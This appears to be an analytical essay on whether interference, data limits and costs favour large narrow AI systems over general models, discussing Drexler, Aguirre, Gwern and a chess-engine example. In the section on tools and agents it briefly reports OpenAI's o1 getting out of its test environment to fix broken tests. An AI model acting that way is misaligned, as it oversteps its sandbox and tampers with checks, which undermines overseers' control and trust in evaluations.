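Under Longpre and colleagues' fitted law, the penalty from interference persists with scale when measured in parameters but shrinks when measured in loss. A model for ten languages needs about 1.75 times as many parameters as a model for one language to do equally well in that language, and this ratio is the same at every size. If both models have the same number of parameters, the gap in loss due to limited capacity shrinks by about two-thirds with each tenfold increase in size. A company that pays for every token it generates may care more about the ratio, while a doctor who only wants correct answers would eventually stop noticing the gap. Neither figure is certain to hold for other domains or much larger models.

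Developers usually pay for specialised systems for reasons other than interference, such as keeping patient data inside a hospital. Those who want to avoid interference have cheaper options than training from scratch. Michaud and colleagues needed much less data to prune and retrain a general model than to train or distil a new one of the same size to the same loss on Python. A separate system is worth its cost only if it does noticeably better than a pruned or fine-tuned general model.

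Many domains have too little data to train a large specialized model. By a common rule of thumb, a language model uses training compute efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Bloomberg's 363 billion tokens of financial text would then suit a model with about 18 billion parameters, and the 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi in MADLAD-400 would suit one with only 400 million. Developers can train on the same data more than once. In games they can also generate new data, because a program can play against itself and the rules determine who won.

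### Interference falls with capacity

The most direct argument against large narrow systems is that interference becomes too small to matter as systems grow. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a broader reason to distrust comparisons at a fixed size. He argues that researchers usually work as if computing power were constant, although it keeps getting cheaper. They build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but a more general method that uses more computation later overtakes it.

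Richard Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, researchers had tried to use the game's special structure, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's lesson favours general methods, but a general method can produce a narrow system. The chess and Go programs he praises were narrow, and each used large-scale search or learning within its domain. His argument is stronger against elaborate designs for keeping tasks apart than against narrow systems, and plain wide networks matched such designs on Meta-World. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling keeps outperforming other approaches but asks for what range of problems this holds.

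But cheaper computing doesn't remove every limit on network size. A robot controller has to respond within a time limit, as Gato did, and a phone has limited memory and battery power. If the largest network that fits these limits is still small enough for tasks to interfere with each other, a specialist can keep its advantage. That advantage may be temporary, because better hardware allows a larger network within the same limits.

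### What a narrow dataset may fail to teach

Broad training may also supply skills that a narrow dataset doesn't teach. Michaud and colleagues showed this with *parity*, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard to learn because flipping any one bit reverses the answer, so knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict it.

In one experiment, networks had to find the parity of 16 particular bits out of 64. Some trained only on this task, while others also trained on four easier tasks, each to find the parity of a different four of the 16 bits. Of the 40 networks that also trained on the easier tasks, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it. Each training batch contained 2,000 examples of the hard task in both cases.

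Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learned the four small parities and the second combined them, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a 4-bit one. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the hard task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

They call the task contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. The easier tasks were also parts of the hard one. This supports including basic examples from the same domain, but gives little reason to add Roman history to a programming model's training data.

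*Skill-it!* (2023) found that learning some skills speeds up the learning of others, but that these links can be rare. When it treated each source in a large collection of legal text as a separate skill, it found only 3.9% of the possible links between them. The sources may have been a poor way to divide the text into skills. Still, data from one field doesn't automatically help with everything else in that field, let alone with other fields.

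### Spreading the cost

The cost of training a general model is spread over many uses, while a specialist model's users must cover its full training cost themselves. But a dense general model uses all its parameters for every request, including the ones that are mostly useful in other domains.

A rough calculation shows when this matters. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and generating a token takes about $2N$. Suppose a company can use an existing general model or train a specialist that does the same job with 1.75 times fewer parameters. The specialist saves $2 \times 0.75N = 1.5N$ operations per token, so it repays its training after

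$$\frac{6ND}{1.5N} = 4D$$

tokens. If it trained on 1 trillion tokens, it must generate 4 trillion before it saves any computation overall. If the general model is ten times as large as the specialist, the company breaks even after $D/3$ tokens, or about 330 billion.

The second result overstates the advantage of specialists, because the company could instead use a smaller general model or a pruned one. The saving is also smaller if the general model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The calculation leaves out the costs of staff, data and replacing the specialist when a better general model appears.

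Developers can fold a specialist into a general model, as Upstage did with its twelve specialists, which removes much of the remaining reason to keep it. This requires access to the specialist and a suitable form of output, which was the difficulty with protein structures. If the general model calls the specialist as a tool instead, the specialist stays in use.

### Specialised services

Drexler (2019) took the position most favourable to narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed that AI could become general as a growing collection of services instead of a single agent. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

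Drexler argued that specialisation has lasting advantages because many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately, and he expected machine learning to benefit from a similar division. He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating French.

A program could coordinate a collection of narrow services by representing each task and each service as a vector, with similar ones close together. It would send a new task to the nearest suitable service. If none was close enough, another service would develop a new one. A user would then have access to general abilities even though each service handled only some of the tasks.

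But these services can be trained on data from many domains. Drexler's main example is translation, a bounded task that could benefit from knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. He expected a system for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from what other parts had learned from mathematics. He also cited a Google network that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a model for one pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. This suggests that sharing a network among language pairs reduces performance only slightly, and he noted that larger multilingual models later outperformed single-pair models.

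Four years later, Drexler reviewed his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models had shown that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still considered task-focused systems safer and easier to build than powerful single agents. But he now thought that developers could make them by adapting general models ("Generality facilitates specialization"), and that most no longer needed narrow training data.

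In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes two ways for an agent to do well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the agent specifically for each task, while in the generalisation-based approach, it can understand new tasks with little or no training on them. Interference is a reason to separate tasks only when developers have data for each one. A hospital facing a new disease has no past cases on which to train a specialist model, so a general model may be the best choice even if it scores somewhat worse on familiar tasks.

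How far a developer can separate skills also depends on what general models have learned. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is mostly a large set of circuits for particular tasks, developers should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a smaller model. If its ability comes from a single unified algorithm, building a narrow system as strong as a general one could be difficult. Their results don't show which is correct, since skills that overlap in the same neurons could still be separate circuits.

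### Tools, agents and a chess engine

Others want narrow systems for safety. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre argues against building artificial general intelligence and superintelligence for now. The essay's website describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine high levels of all three until their developers can guarantee that the systems are secure, but would encourage many other kinds of AI.

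A system falls outside the prohibition if it lacks any one of these properties. A driverless car can act on its own and drive well without being general. A general model that only answers questions could also fall outside it. Aguirre's proposal therefore doesn't depend on interference. If narrow systems were also better at their tasks, companies would give up less by following the proposal. If they were worse, a government would have to require them or society would have to accept the loss in performance.

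In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that such restrictions would be unstable. He defines a tool as a system that gives people information and an agent as one that acts. His economic argument is that people slow down the work. If human checks take up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

He also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how much computation to spend and which outside resources to use. He adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by giving answers and taking no other action. That last argument assumes the agent has enough data to recognize when acting doesn't help.

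*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues, citing newer models, that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies also want such systems because users do. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

None of these arguments shows that an agent must be general. A program that trades shares in microseconds is an agent in one domain, and Gwern uses such programs to show how people slow a system down. His argument could still favour breadth indirectly, because an agent that works in many settings needs many skills. Michaud and colleagues make that connection when they suggest that a world of narrow tools might carry less risk of losing control.

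A chess engine is a narrow system that is still strong and actively chooses its moves. A simple version lists its legal moves, works out the opponent's possible replies and its own answers to them, and scores the positions that result. Suppose move A leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and move B to +1 or 0. A strong opponent would answer A with the reply that gives −5, so the engine plays B. By repeating this over a huge number of positions, a program can beat any human player even though it can only play chess.

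A chess engine is a tool when it shows its move to a person, but the same engine becomes an agent if another line of code sends the move to a chess server, where it can play thousands of games with no one watching. *AGI isn't just a technology* describes a chess program's agency as limited, since it can only make moves in a game. That limit comes from the program's inputs and outputs and has nothing to do with how well it plays.

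Chess also shows how people can lose their role in a narrow system. In "advanced chess", human players team up with engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used engines to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the engines' suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Human players now mostly prepare openings.

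### A genome model and a medical licence

Interference alone seems to leave only a little room for large narrow systems. The best candidates have a lot of data that barely resembles text, and are either heavily used or under strict limits on running cost. One can test this by imagining a genome model with 500 billion parameters, trained from scratch only on DNA.

DNA has a four-letter alphabet and no sentences, so adding English text would probably do little to help the genome model predict it, and might use up capacity. That makes the model a good candidate for a large narrow system. If the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applied to DNA, the model would need about 10 trillion letters. A thousand human genomes contain about 3 trillion, but any two people's genomes differ at only about one position in a thousand, so most of this data would be repetition. The developer would need DNA from many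 species to give a model of this size enough to learn.

Even if the genome model outperformed every general model, interference might not be the reason, because the general models may not have trained on much DNA. A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same DNA and add text to one model's training data, with extra training steps so that both saw the same amount of DNA. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether adding text still hurt performance on DNA as the models grew. Adding text might also improve some results, because text about genes could help with questions that sequences alone don't answer.

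A biologist may want a general model that reads papers and calls the genome model for predictions. The genome model would remain narrow at a large scale, but it wouldn't be the best choice for the whole job. Being narrow wouldn't necessarily make it safe, since a model that can design useful genes may also be able to design harmful ones.

The second case is a general model that a company licenses only for medicine. If training on other tasks made the model worse at medicine, the licence doesn't change that, so the model wouldn't be evidence that interference favours narrow systems. The company may have chosen the restriction because it tested the model only on medical work, or because it doesn't want to be liable for other uses.

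The model's breadth may even be useful, because a bounded job can draw on knowledge from many fields, as in Drexler's translation example. A doctor might ask the model to explain a diagnosis in Portuguese, check the statistics in a drug trial or write a letter to an insurer.

The company could enforce the licence with a filter that rejects requests outside it, but the filter would have to judge borderline cases, such as a question about a poison that is also a drug. If the company released the weights, a user could remove the filter. A regulator who wanted a medical system that couldn't write malicious software would need one that had never learned to program, or a reliable way to remove that ability, and might have to accept somewhat worse medical performance.
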